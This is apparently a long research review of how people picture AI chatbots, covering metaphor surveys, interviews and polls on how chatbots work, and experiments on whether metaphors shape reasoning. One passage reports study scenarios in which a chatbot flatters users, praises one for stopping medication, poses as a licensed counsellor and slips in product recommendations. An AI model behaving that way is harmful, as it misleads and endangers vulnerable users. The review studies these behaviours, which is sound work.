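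If such errors are random, they mostly cancel out over a thousand answers a month, and comparisons between months or groups can still be informative. The claim that people see AI as warm is less certain, because it depends on where the scale's zero point is. An answer scores above zero when it is closer to the average warm word than to the average cold one, so a sentence about predicting words can score as warm without expressing any feeling. The method scores "It grinds my gears" as warm, so it may score nearly everything as warm.

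Competence also combines knowledge and power, which are separate in the metaphors. In *God, Servant, Master or Friend?*, Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust arrange popular metaphors for AI by how much it knows, how much power it has and whether it does good or harm. A library holds a great deal of knowledge but does nothing by itself, while a genie can do almost anything but need not know much. Both themes score as competent, though people would expect very different things from them.

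### Fifteen months of change

During the study, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so a 34% rise would, for example, take a share from 20% to about 27%, and a 41% rise would take a warmth score from 0.07 to about 0.10. Both shifts are noticeable, but they don't mean that Americans went from seeing AI as a machine to seeing it as a friend.

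The themes changed in line with the scores, with "assistant", "robot", "teacher", "friend", "child" and "god" becoming more common and "search engine", "computer" and "synthesizer" less common. This is largely the same finding, since the scores come from the same sentences. It also suggests that average competence could fall without anyone changing their mind about what AI can do. "Search engine" scored high on competence and lower on warmth, while "friend" scored high on warmth and only moderately on competence. If people switch from the first comparison to the second, average warmth rises and average competence falls.

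Three trends are uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. It gives "mirror" a correlation with time of 0.69 in its list of themes and −0.70 in its graph. The list shows a significant rise for "library", but the graph of significant trends omits it. "Tool" has a correlation of 0.91 marked as not significant, which is impossible with 12 months of data, so the correlation, the significance label, or both must be wrong.

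The trends also rest on only twelve monthly points. The correlation between warmth and time is 0.62, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.88. The rise in human-likeness is more certain, with a correlation of 0.80 and a range of about 0.4 to 0.94. The team tested 20 themes and three scores, so about one trend would probably look significant by chance. The most likely candidates are those that only just reached significance, such as the fall in competence (−0.60).

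The researchers surveyed a new sample each month, so they did not observe any individual changing their mind. The makeup of the samples also changed. Between May 2023 and February 2024, the share of White participants fell from 73.8% to 56.2%, while the share of Black participants rose from 11.4% to 21.3%. The share of women rose from 49.3% in May 2023 to 59.9% in January 2024. Participants of colour and women gave more human-like metaphors than others did. If the monthly figures are not weighted, part of the rise in such metaphors may reflect the changing sample, although the differences between groups are probably too small to account for all of it.

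A simpler explanation for the remaining rise is that more people had used a chatbot by 2024. Someone who has only read about AI may think of a powerful computer, while someone who has asked ChatGPT for help with a letter may think of an assistant. But "robot" also became more common, which direct experience probably doesn't explain, because few participants are likely to have had a robot at home.

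### Differences between groups

Men trusted AI more than women did and were more willing to use it. Their metaphors scored as warmer and more competent but less human-like. Men were more likely to compare AI to teachers, search engines and computers, while women and non-binary people were more likely to compare it to robots and genies.

Participants of colour, and Black participants in particular, trusted AI more than white participants did. Their metaphors scored higher on warmth, competence and human-likeness. They more often compared AI to a genie or a god, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine. This surprised Cheng and colleagues because researchers have documented AI systems that perform worse for people who are not white, and earlier surveys had not found race to be a significant predictor of attitudes.

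Older participants also trusted AI more, contrary to the pattern in earlier research. People over 37 more often compared it to a friend, while younger people more often compared it to a search engine, a mirror, a child, an animal or a genie. Most of the older participants were middle-aged, since few participants were 65 or over. People in their fifties who take paid surveys online are also probably more comfortable with computers than others their age.

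The differences in trust are modest. After the researchers controlled for AI use and the metaphors, women and non-binary people scored 0.22 points lower than men on the five-point trust scale, and participants of colour scored 0.13 points higher than white participants. The gap between the youngest and the oldest participant was 0.38 points.

Cheng and colleagues warn that groups who use more human-like metaphors may be at greater risk of relying on AI too much. Their own results make this doubtful for women, who used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Human-like metaphors can also be hostile, such as "thief". The correlation between human-likeness and warmth is about 0.45 across the 20 themes, but only 0.17 across individual answers. We can therefore tell very little about whether someone thinks AI means well from the fact that they compared it to a person.

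### Do the metaphors predict trust?

The paper's summary states that the metaphors and scores "strongly predict" trust in AI and willingness to adopt it, and gives figures of 21% and 18% of the variance. Variance measures how much people's answers differ, and predictors explain more of it the more accurately they predict each person's answer. Both figures include the contribution of age, gender, race, the month of the survey and frequency of AI use, which explained 12% of the variance in trust on their own. Adding the 20 themes raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. The metaphors and their scores therefore contributed 9 of the 21 points for trust and 8 of the 18 for willingness to adopt AI.

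In practice, the metaphors and scores improve the prediction only slightly. Suppose that guessing the average trust score for everyone leaves a typical error of one point. Using demographics and AI use reduces the error to about 0.94, and adding the metaphors and scores reduces it to about 0.89. A sentence that takes a minute to write is reasonable evidence if it improves the guess at all, but "strongly" overstates how much it helps.

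Frequency of AI use was the best single predictor of trust, followed closely by warmth and competence. The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of warmth and competence, because the researchers rescaled every predictor to run from 0 to 1. The warmest answer in the sample goes with 1.26 more points of trust than the coldest, but most people's answers are much closer together. Two people whose warmth answers differ by a tenth of the range would differ in predicted trust by about 0.13 points.

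Among the themes, "thief" had by far the largest effect, lowering predicted trust by 0.60 points. "Brain" and "god" each raised it by about 0.15. "Friend", "assistant" and "teacher" were associated with higher trust when the researchers used the themes alone, but not once they also included warmth and competence.

The result for "thief" is nearly true by definition. Someone who writes that AI steals artists' work is unlikely to agree that it will have a positive effect on most people, because both answers express one opinion, as with the complaints about greed in the #RIPTwitter tweets. Participants also wrote their metaphor before they rated their trust, so describing a thief may have lowered the ratings that followed. The researchers acknowledge this possible order effect. They also acknowledge that a survey taken at one moment can't show whether metaphors change attitudes, attitudes produce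 metaphors, or experience with AI produces both. One reason for caution about the first possibility is that, in an experiment with 815 participants, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* found that human-like wording did not substantially change how readers saw AI.

### Metaphors that nobody asked for

Other researchers collect metaphors that people have already published. Esbrí-Blasco (2024), in *Metaphorical conceptualization of AI in digital discourse*, analysed blog posts from 2017 to 2024 and found writers describing AI as an invading alien and, in one post, as a slave who must obey its master. She mapped the slave comparison part by part, matching the user to the master, the prompt to the order, and the AI's lack of a will of its own to the slave's lack of freedom. This gives a much fuller account of a single metaphor than a survey answer does. But she chose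 metaphors for their richness and left out generic ones such as "tool", which was the most common answer in the survey. The survey had no theme for aliens or slaves. It is a better guide to what most people say when they have no particular point to make.

People who publish metaphors for AI usually use them to make an argument. Pease and colleagues give the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who answered complaints about AI's energy use by observing that training a human takes a lot of energy too. He had earlier insisted that AI systems were tools and not "creatures". An analyst who collected both remarks would learn what Altman was arguing each time, but not necessarily how he pictures AI.

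The best-known metaphor among critics is the "stochastic parrot", a phrase from 2021 for a language model that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The phrase has its own literature, but in the survey parrots are a small part of the "animal" theme, which accounts for 2% of the answers. One participant applied the comparison to people too, writing that humans and AI are "just different breeds of parrots".

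The two kinds of evidence also seem to disagree about how AI metaphors are changing. The survey found them becoming warmer. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), a blog post that compares a list of metaphors made in August 2024 with one made in 2025, describes a move from wonder (crystal balls, oracles, wizards) to criticism (funhouse mirrors, snake oil, theft). Part of the difference is timing, because the survey ended in August 2024, when the blogger's comparison begins. The 2024 list also came from public discussion, while the 2025 list came from academic literature. The blogger notes that critical scholars and teachers had largely taken over from companies and enthusiasts in coining metaphors. Critics may have become more prominent while the public grew fonder of AI assistants.

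A much larger study of public discussion found results similar to the survey's. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts about language models and health from December 2022 to December 2024. Their tone was generally positive and became more so over time. Most scored below zero for human-likeness, as most survey answers did, and the scores varied more on TikTok and Reddit, where ordinary people post more of the content, than in professional outlets. The agreement is encouraging, but the study covers only health, where stories of AI helping a patient may be more common than stories of AI taking a job.

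*Frictionless Love* (2026) combines the two approaches by converting Reddit posts about AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as partners or friends, into the survey's format. A language model picks out the passages in which someone interacts with a companion, looks for metaphorical words, and rewrites the result as "Artificial Intelligence is like X because Y". For example, one post used the words "respond really well" about a companion called Riku, and the model's output compares AI to a boyfriend who replies with affection. The person who wrote the post never made that comparison, and might reject it because they see Riku as a boyfriend and not merely like one. The template makes the posts easier to count, but the reason after "because" comes from the model, not the writer.

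### Other people and other blanks

Several researchers have since used similar prompts with other groups. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, pupils completed the sentence "Generative artificial intelligence is like … because …", and their answers include a friend, a psychologist, a brain and a wise person. These comparisons overlap a good deal with the American ones, which suggests that they are not specific to Prolific or the United States. The reasons vary more. One pupil called AI a friend "because it is always there for us", which is almost the reason the American participant gave for comparing it to a friend who can't get up and leave. The two answers differ only in tone, and a theme called "friend" would include both.

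Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025) surveys other studies. Chinese students of English compared generative AI to people, tools and brains, but also to food, drink and medicine, which are not themes in the American study. Vietnamese teachers called it a magic key, a diligent assistant and a double-edged sword. Some of these differences may come from each country's language and schooling. Some may also arise because researchers asked learners and teachers about a tool for their own work, which is easy to compare to medicine because a little helps and too much does harm.

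None of these studies extends the American series, because they changed the wording, the people or both. The closest thing to a later check on the public is Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026), which reports the type of technology that 5,119 members of a representative panel named first when asked about AI in February 2026. Chatbots were the most common answer, and about one in ten people named robots or science fiction. In the metaphor survey, 8% of answers fell under "robot". The questions are too different to compare the percentages, but both surveys suggest that only a minority think of AI as the robot from films. The Pew result also helps to interpret the metaphors, since people who picture a chatbot when they hear "AI" are thinking of something that talks, and may choose "assistant" or "friend" for that reason alone.

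Asking people to write one metaphor also hides how many others they would accept. Somebody who answers "tool" may agree entirely that AI is a thief, but the survey would record only "tool". *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design* (2026) addresses this by adding a second stage, as French and Hancock had done for feeds. The researchers first elicited 598 candidate metaphors from users and discarded those that were not metaphors. In January 2025 they recruited just over 300 raters each for ChatGPT, Twitter and YouTube. After practising on comparisons for a park, such as a community centre or medicine, each person rated how well 30 metaphors fitted their experience on a five-point scale. With ratings like these for "thief", a researcher could tell whether only 0.5% of people see AI that way, or whether more do but only 0.5% think of it first.

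## What do people think a chatbot is doing?

Someone who compares AI to an assistant has not explained where the assistant gets its answers. It could look them up, remember them, work them out or invent them. Since ChatGPT appeared, researchers have asked people about this more directly, in focus groups, interviews and surveys. A chatbot produces words instead of choosing among posts that other people wrote, so its users wonder where the words came from, whereas users of a feed wonder why they are seeing a particular post.

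Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed chatbots. Participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how the chatbot uses it, what characteristics the chatbot has, and what users can expect of it. They formed these theories by drawing on their own chats, comparing chatbots to familiar objects, and trying to interpret terms such as "machine learning". Someone who hears that term could reasonably conclude that a chatbot learns from every conversation, although its weights stay fixed while people use it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts methods for inspecting models to non-expert audiences, includes a quiz with a version of this belief as a wrong answer: that showing a model three examples permanently changes its weights for all users.

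### Libraries and search engines

The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed adults in the United States and India who used a chatbot at least once a week and followed the news. Interviewees shared their screens, showed how they used chatbots, went through old conversations and talked about what they were doing. CNTI chose them for variety and avoided giving numbers, so the interviews show what some regular users believe but not how common each belief is.

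In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, one Indian interviewee describes chatbots as "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored. Others thought chatbots collected data from "sources like Google and YouTube". People inferred from this that chatbots have no views of their own, and many of the Indian interviewees used them to escape bias in the news media. One chose Perplexity, a search product that writes its answers with AI, to avoid "one-sided opinions". An American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion". CNTI points out that the models learned largely from the media these people were trying to avoid.

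The library theory can also explain a chatbot's mistakes, which may be why people keep believing it when the chatbot is wrong. One interviewee asked about college football games and received the previous year's schedule. Another noticed that all the articles a chatbot linked to dated from early 2024. To someone who pictures a library, these are old books on the shelf, and a more specific request should bring the new ones. The interviewees did respond with more specific prompts. Well over half of all the interviewees said a chatbot had given them inaccurate information at least once, but few could describe an example, and they kept using chatbots.

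Only one interviewee, an American, wondered how much of an answer came from each source, and imagined telling the chatbot to balance Fox News and CNN 50/50. This theory is more detailed than the library one, but it may be no more accurate, because a model does not record how much each source contributed to a sentence.

The library picture is older than chatbots. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites research from 2008 in which undergraduates pictured the internet as a "huge information resource" and had no sense of the infrastructure behind it. People who have spent years typing questions into a search box could easily carry that picture over to a chatbot, which has a similar text box.

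### Words for minds

CNTI's interviewees also said that chatbots "know", "understand" and "think". CNTI thinks they used these words because they had no others for what a chatbot does. The words were clearly just a shortcut in some cases, but seemed to reinforce a misconception in others. People who cite an article have usually read it, so interviewees often assumed that a chatbot had "read" the pages it linked to and that its answer reflected them accurately. Many took the links themselves as proof of accuracy. One American saw no need to check the sources because it was always possible to check them.

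A word like "thinks" doesn't show whether a speaker is using shorthand or expressing a belief. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask, for example, whether a chatbot could link to a page that contradicts its answer. Some chatbots also encourage this vocabulary by displaying "Thinking" while they prepare a reply.

Answers to survey questions that ask directly about minds are not much easier to interpret. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 37% of American adults in September 2025 said their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47% said it did not and 16% were not sure. Only 353 people answered, so the ten-point gap could be due to chance. Someone who answers yes may believe the assistant has plans of its own, or only that it is trying to answer the question.

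*Testing, Socializing, Exploring* (Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues, 2024) reports on nine focus groups in which researchers could see children's theories of ChatGPT forming. The groups met at an American science museum in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and the 24 children, aged 10 to 14, could ask it whatever they liked. They sometimes tested what it knew and could do, sometimes treated it as a peer, and sometimes were mainly curious about the poems, jokes and essays it produced. Testing ChatGPT was a way to investigate how it works, much as Nora did when she timed her Facebook posts. Children who chatted with it as a peer were already acting as if it were a person, whether or not they would say so in an interview.

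### Explaining a strange answer

People don't need a theory of a chatbot until it gives them an odd answer to explain. In *How Do People Develop Folk Theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, Di Lodovico, Torrielli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about the outputs of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The participants' theories varied widely, and some seemed specific to image generators. They also attributed various "mental states" to the model. Some of their reasoning was inductive, from examples to a rule, and some was deductive, from a general belief to a particular image.

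Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a picture of a salmon in a river and gets slices of fillet floating downstream. Reasoning inductively, they might ask for a tuna and a cod, get more fillets, and conclude that the model learned about fish from pictures of food. Reasoning deductively, they might start from the belief that the model copies photographs from the internet, and conclude that it found this salmon on a fishmonger's website. They might also decide that the model misunderstood them or was joking, which would attribute a mental state to it. Only the inductive reasoner has tested anything, and getting fillets for all three fish would also be consistent with the model copying photographs.

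People with different backgrounds can explain the same odd chatbot reply very differently. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* summarises work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) on nonsensical replies. People who had studied computer science or used LLMs heavily treated such replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord, found them uncanny and became more afraid of AI in general. Recognising an error requires some idea of what the software should have done. The novices lacked this, so they attributed the replies to the model's own will.

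Manipulative replies are harder to explain because they are often fluent and pleasant. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month. Participants discussed 11 scenarios based on reported incidents. Each scenario had a manipulative reply and a neutral one, but the researchers did not tell participants this beforehand. In one, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path. In the manipulative reply, the chatbot says it is proud of them, while in the neutral one it recommends speaking to a healthcare provider. In another, a user asks which colour of light helps with sleep, and the manipulative reply adds products to buy.

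Participants explained the same behaviour in different ways. One thought a chatbot that agreed with everything was "echoing your view so you stay engaged", while another found a chatbot's praise for stopping medication heart-warming. Some saw a needlessly long answer about a coding bug as thorough, and others felt it wasted their time. One person who rated their own knowledge of AI at 2 out of 5 described a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact". When a reply matched what people thought chatbots normally did, they tended to think it needed no explanation.

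Shi and colleagues also asked who was responsible. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 of the 34 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user, and 2 blamed nobody. When it produced a list of doubtful academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Inventing a reference looks like a malfunction rather than a decision somebody made, unlike posing as a counsellor. But blaming someone is not quite the same as having a theory of how the behaviour arose, because a person can hold a company responsible for a fault it never intended.

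Neither explanation fits flattery very well. Developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its replies. If the raters prefer replies that praise them, the model will produce more praise, even if nobody at the company asked for it. One participant came close to this explanation by saying the model might have a bias, although that word could mean many other things.

The interviewers may have influenced some of these explanations. If a participant saw nothing manipulative in a scenario, the interviewer defined the type of manipulation it contained before the discussion continued. The paper reports that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 (68%). The figures disagree, perhaps because the higher one includes people who agreed only after hearing the definition. If so, their explanations came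 partly from the interviewer.

### Where a hotel booking goes

Chatbots increasingly pass information to other services, so people also need a theory of who receives what they type. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, to book a hotel in New York with two chatbots. Google's Gemini searched through the company's own Google Hotels, while ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. The researchers supplied the prompts and false personal details, and stopped participants just before they submitted the booking. Participants then drew how they thought their data had travelled, explaining as they drew.

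A drawing with boxes and arrows is closer to a mental model than to a folk theory because a person can follow the arrows to work out, for example, who has their credit card number. Wang and colleagues found four such models.

| Model | How the booking works | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | The chatbot exchanges data with its parent company and completes the booking itself | 4 | 0 |
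| Medium | The chatbot is only a window, and the parent company makes the booking through the hotel service | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | The chatbot and its parent company are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | The chatbot deals directly with the hotel service, and the parent company does not appear | 9 | 21 |

People's models of the chatbot affected what they considered relevant to trust. One man with the key player model believed that Google had strict rules for personal data, but he did not assume that Gemini followed them. People with the representation model did not distinguish between Gemini and Google. One of them would not give Gemini payment details because of Google's past privacy problems, while another was not very worried because "Gemini is Google" and she knew the company.

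Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. This surprised Wang and colleagues, because people usually trust a service more when one company provides all of it. They attribute the result partly to the Expedia icon on the ChatGPT screen, which gave participants a clue about where their data was going. Gemini also showed a Google Hotels icon, but most participants did not notice it or regarded it as part of Google.

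The icon probably explains why everybody drew the same diagram for ChatGPT, but it explains their lack of concern less well. Of the nine participants who held the agent model of both chatbots, eight had concerns about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT, according to the researchers' table. Their feelings about Google may have mattered more than their diagrams. The tasks also differed, because ChatGPT could not complete a booking and sent people to Expedia's site for the last step. Wang and colleagues stress that the simpler model was not more accurate. None of the ChatGPT drawings with the agent model shows data going to OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT and receives what people type into it.

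### Choosing from four answers

Interviews can't show how many people hold each theory. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, which carries out polls, surveyed 2,301 American adults. They weighted the results to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, and made the data public. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Far fewer knew how. When the survey asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, the answers were:

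- 45%: "looking up the exact answer in a database";
- 28%: "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned";
- 21%: following a script of prewritten responses;
- 6%: a person in the background writes each answer.

Regular users answered almost exactly as everyone else did: 44% of them said a chatbot looks up answers in a database, and 27% said it predicts the next word. Using a chatbot evidently teaches people little about how it produces answers, probably because a looked-up answer and a composed one look the same on the screen.

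Some people must have guessed, because the four shares add up to 100% and leave no room for anyone who did not know. Suppose that nobody sincerely believed that a person writes the answers, and that guessers were equally likely to pick any of the four. The 6% who chose a person would then be a quarter of the guessers, so 24% of the sample would have guessed. Taking 6 points off each answer leaves 39% for the database, 22% for the next word and 15% for the script, so the database is still well ahead. But people who guess choose what sounds right, and a database probably sounds more like a computer than a person does, so more of the guesses may have gone to the database.

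Asked in the same survey how AI learns to write, only 39% chose the answer that it "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles", while 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users and college graduates did better. Someone can know about the training and still choose the database answer if they think the chatbot stored the books it read and now searches them.

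Not everyone who knew that chatbots make things up chose the prediction answer either. About half of the respondents (51%) knew what it means for AI to "hallucinate", but only 28% chose the next word. So at least 23% knew about hallucinations and still thought that the chatbot looked up its answers, followed a script or had a person writing them. These beliefs can be consistent, because a database can contain false entries and a person can lie.

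### Is "looks it up" wrong?

The blog post counts everyone outside the 28% as wrong, which is fair for a language model on its own, because it has no database to consult. But the survey asked about AI responding to a prompt, and most people think of a product when asked that.

Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and the model then writes its answer from the pages the search finds. In the hotel study, ChatGPT got its hotel options from Expedia, which presumably keeps its rooms and prices in a database. A participant would therefore have been right to say that the chatbot looked up the prices, and also right to say that it predicted the words of the sentences containing them.

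Search engines now also show summaries written by AI. According to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults say they read these summaries, which appear above search results. Someone who meets AI mainly in this form types a query, then gets a paragraph and links to pages, so "looking it up" describes that experience well.

The phrase "exact answer" is still wrong when a chatbot searches the web. Suppose the search finds a museum's web page that lists opening times of 10 o'clock on weekdays and 11 on Sundays. The model might still write that the museum opens at 10 on Sunday, because it composes a new sentence instead of copying the one on the page. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a database would blame the museum's page for the mistake.

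Some of the other "wrong" answers are also partly true. Many companies have had customer service bots that send prewritten replies, and people who chose the script may have been thinking of one of those. Developers do train models partly on sample answers, so the 23% who thought that people typed in answers were describing a real stage of training, although they overlooked the much larger quantity of ordinary text. The "correct" answer is also a simplification, because it describes how a model produces text but leaves out the ratings that developers use to adjust the model.

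A more careful question can separate beliefs about the model from beliefs about the product. *PatchLens* describes a correct answer from "a chatbot that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools" and asks what the model did. Anyone who still chooses a database has a mistaken theory of the model. The Searchlight question can't distinguish that person from someone who has watched ChatGPT search the web.

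### Why the shares differ so much

In the metaphor survey described earlier, 9% of answers compared AI to a search engine and 5% to a library, together less than a third of the share that chose the database. In February 2026, Pew asked Americans which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 7% images and videos, 6% generative AI or LLMs, and only 3% search engines (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*).

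| Survey | Question | Answer format | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors | Best metaphor for how AI works | Own words | May 2023 to August 2024 | 14% search engine or library |
| Searchlight | What AI does when it responds to a prompt | Choice of four | August 2025 | 45% database |
| Pew | Technology that first comes to mind | Own words | February 2026 | 3% search engine |

The Pew figure doesn't measure how many people think AI looks things up, because someone who answered "ChatGPT" named a product without indicating how they think it works. The same person could have chosen the database in the Searchlight survey without contradicting themselves. Still, the answers show that most Americans don't think first of search engines when they hear "AI".

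The metaphor survey did ask how AI works, so its 14% is a fairer comparison. But each participant gave only one metaphor, and many metaphors, such as an assistant, a teacher, a robot or a genie, are compatible with looking things up. The 14% is closer to the share of people for whom looking things up is AI's most obvious feature than to the share who believe AI does it. Assuming everyone in that 14% would have chosen the database from a list, the two surveys would agree if about 36% of the others (31 of the remaining 86 in every hundred) also chose it. That seems plausible, especially for people who had never thought about the question.

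The wording probably helped the database answer too. "Guessing" is unflattering, and someone whose chatbot is usually right may reject it for that reason, even if they have heard that chatbots predict words. "Looking up the exact answer" sounds like what a reliable computer should do. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) words the answers differently. Its question "How do LLMs generate text?" offers "repeatedly predicting the next most likely word" as an answer, with no mention of guessing. It also splits the lookup theory into two wrong answers, that LLMs use search engines and that they copy text. Someone who believes chatbots look up their answers would have to pick one, and each might attract fewer people than Searchlight's single database. The researchers asked only participants who had just received an explanation of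 LLMs, so the results could not show what the public believes.

The surveys also asked about different things. People completing "AI is like ___" could be thinking of robots, image generators or the future of work. The Searchlight question was only about a system that answers prompts, so a database comes to mind more naturally.

Changes over time may explain part of the gap, but they could have moved the database's share in either direction. Comparisons to search engines were becoming less common during the metaphor survey, which suggests a smaller share for the database a year later. However, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users web search between the end of that survey and the Searchlight poll, so by August 2025 more people had seen a chatbot look something up. Differences between the samples probably matter less. The metaphor survey used paid online participants, who may have more experience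 with AI than the average American, but in the Searchlight data regular users chose the database almost as often as everyone else.

The answer format is probably the largest cause, because people answer an open question with what comes to mind, but they may accept a description from a list that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Researchers could measure its effect by asking a random half of one sample to explain in their own words what a chatbot does, and the other half to choose from a list. If they then gave the first half the list too, they could count how many of the people who had written "assistant" chose the database.

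## Do metaphors and folk theories change what people do?

Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database has less reason to check them than someone who believes that it predicts words. The conclusion that a better explanation or metaphor would make people more careful depends on three separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Beliefs go along with behaviour. A survey could show this by finding that people who choose the database answer check fewer replies.
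- Beliefs cause behaviour. A survey can't show this, because people who are short of time may neither check replies nor think about where they come from. Researchers have to change the belief in a randomly chosen group, keep everything else the same, and record what people then do.
- A metaphor supplied from outside changes beliefs. Researchers have to give randomly chosen groups different metaphors and compare their beliefs afterwards. They also need a group that gets no metaphor, or they can't tell which of the metaphors had an effect.

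The surveys and interviews described so far mostly concern whether beliefs and behaviour go together, and the link is weak. In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, people's metaphors slightly improved predictions of how much they trusted AI, but trust is an attitude, and the survey did not record behaviour. Kempton's informant Bill was sure that a high thermostat setting heated the house faster, but he still sometimes avoided using a high setting. Testing the other two claims requires experiments.

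### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on supplied metaphors are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The others read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

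The researchers had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. People wanted to catch the beast and kill or cage it, but to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. Applied to crime, the first approach suggests police and prisons, and the second suggests tackling causes such as poverty and bad schools. The students' answers followed this pattern, with 74% of those who had read about the beast proposing enforcement, compared with 56% of those who had read about the virus. Four online experiments then varied the wording and the task.

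| Where "beast" or "virus" appeared | Task | People | Enforcement (beast) | Enforcement (virus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the report (students) | Propose a solution | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | Propose a solution | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Only in a vocabulary task beforehand | Propose a solution | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence | Choose an issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
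| One word in the last sentence | Choose an issue to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

In the vocabulary task, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. Which word they were given made no difference, so having a beast or a virus in mind was not enough. The metaphor also had no effect when it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by affecting how people understand what they read next. For instance, readers then learned that the city's "defense systems" had weakened, which means one thing if the threat is an animal and another if it is an infection.

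Few students recognized the metaphor's influence: only 15 of the 485 named it as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the crime figures. In the two online experiments where a metaphor had an effect, it shifted the share choosing enforcement by 18 to 22 percentage points, compared with a gap of about 8 points between Republicans and other participants.

### The dispute over the crime experiments

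In a second series of experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, 2013) replaced the open question with a list of measures, and the metaphors still affected people's choices. The list had three measures that the researchers counted as enforcement (more street patrols, longer prison sentences and neighbourhood watch programmes), along with better education, and more jobs and welfare.

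Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated this version with several changes. They added a group that read "Crime is a problem" to see whether the beast, the virus or both had influenced people. Half of the reports left out later phrases that might support either metaphor, such as the one about defence systems. In the first two of the four experiments, participants also ranked the measures before reading the report. Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two measures involved enforcement.

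None of the experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. The first three had 252 to 259 participants each, and Steen and colleagues calculated that each had little more than a one in four chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026 people. The average score was 1.05 with the beast metaphor, 1.09 with the virus metaphor and 1.10 with no metaphor.

Reading about crime did seem to change people's preferences. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the first experiment, which used a Dutch text about the city of Almere, and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the second, which used the American text. It rose about as much whichever version people read. The rise may have happened because people were asked about the country's ten largest cities before reading and about a city where crime was climbing afterwards.

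The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), replied the following year in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They argued that Steen and colleagues had put one measure, neighbourhood watch, in the wrong category. On a scale from 0 (social reform) to 100 (enforcement), 35 raters in an earlier study had given it an average of 59, but 242 new raters gave it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved it to the reform category and looked only at each person's first choice. With these changes, beast readers in the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues were about 5 percentage points more likely than virus readers to choose enforcement. A new experiment with 526 people found almost the same gap.

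They had reasons to move the measure, but they moved it after seeing that the old category gave no effect. Choosing categories afterwards gives a researcher more chances of finding an effect. Their second new experiment is better evidence because it left out neighbourhood watch. It offered 521 people only two measures, street patrols and education. Among beast readers, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of virus readers.

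Psychologists often measure such differences with Cohen's w, which is 0 when the groups do not differ. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. The figures for the 485 students give a w of about 0.18, and the experiment with two measures gave 0.09. If the true value is close to 0.09, an experiment needs nearly 1,000 people reading one metaphor or the other to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The largest experiment by Steen and colleagues had 697 such people, because its other participants read about a "problem". Their result and the reply are therefore compatible, and both suggest that the effect is small.

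The comparison with politics did not hold in the experiment with two measures, where 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats preferred patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between the metaphors. Even the larger effect from 2011 was on people's advice for a fictional city, not on what they did about crime where they live.

### One agent with several descriptions

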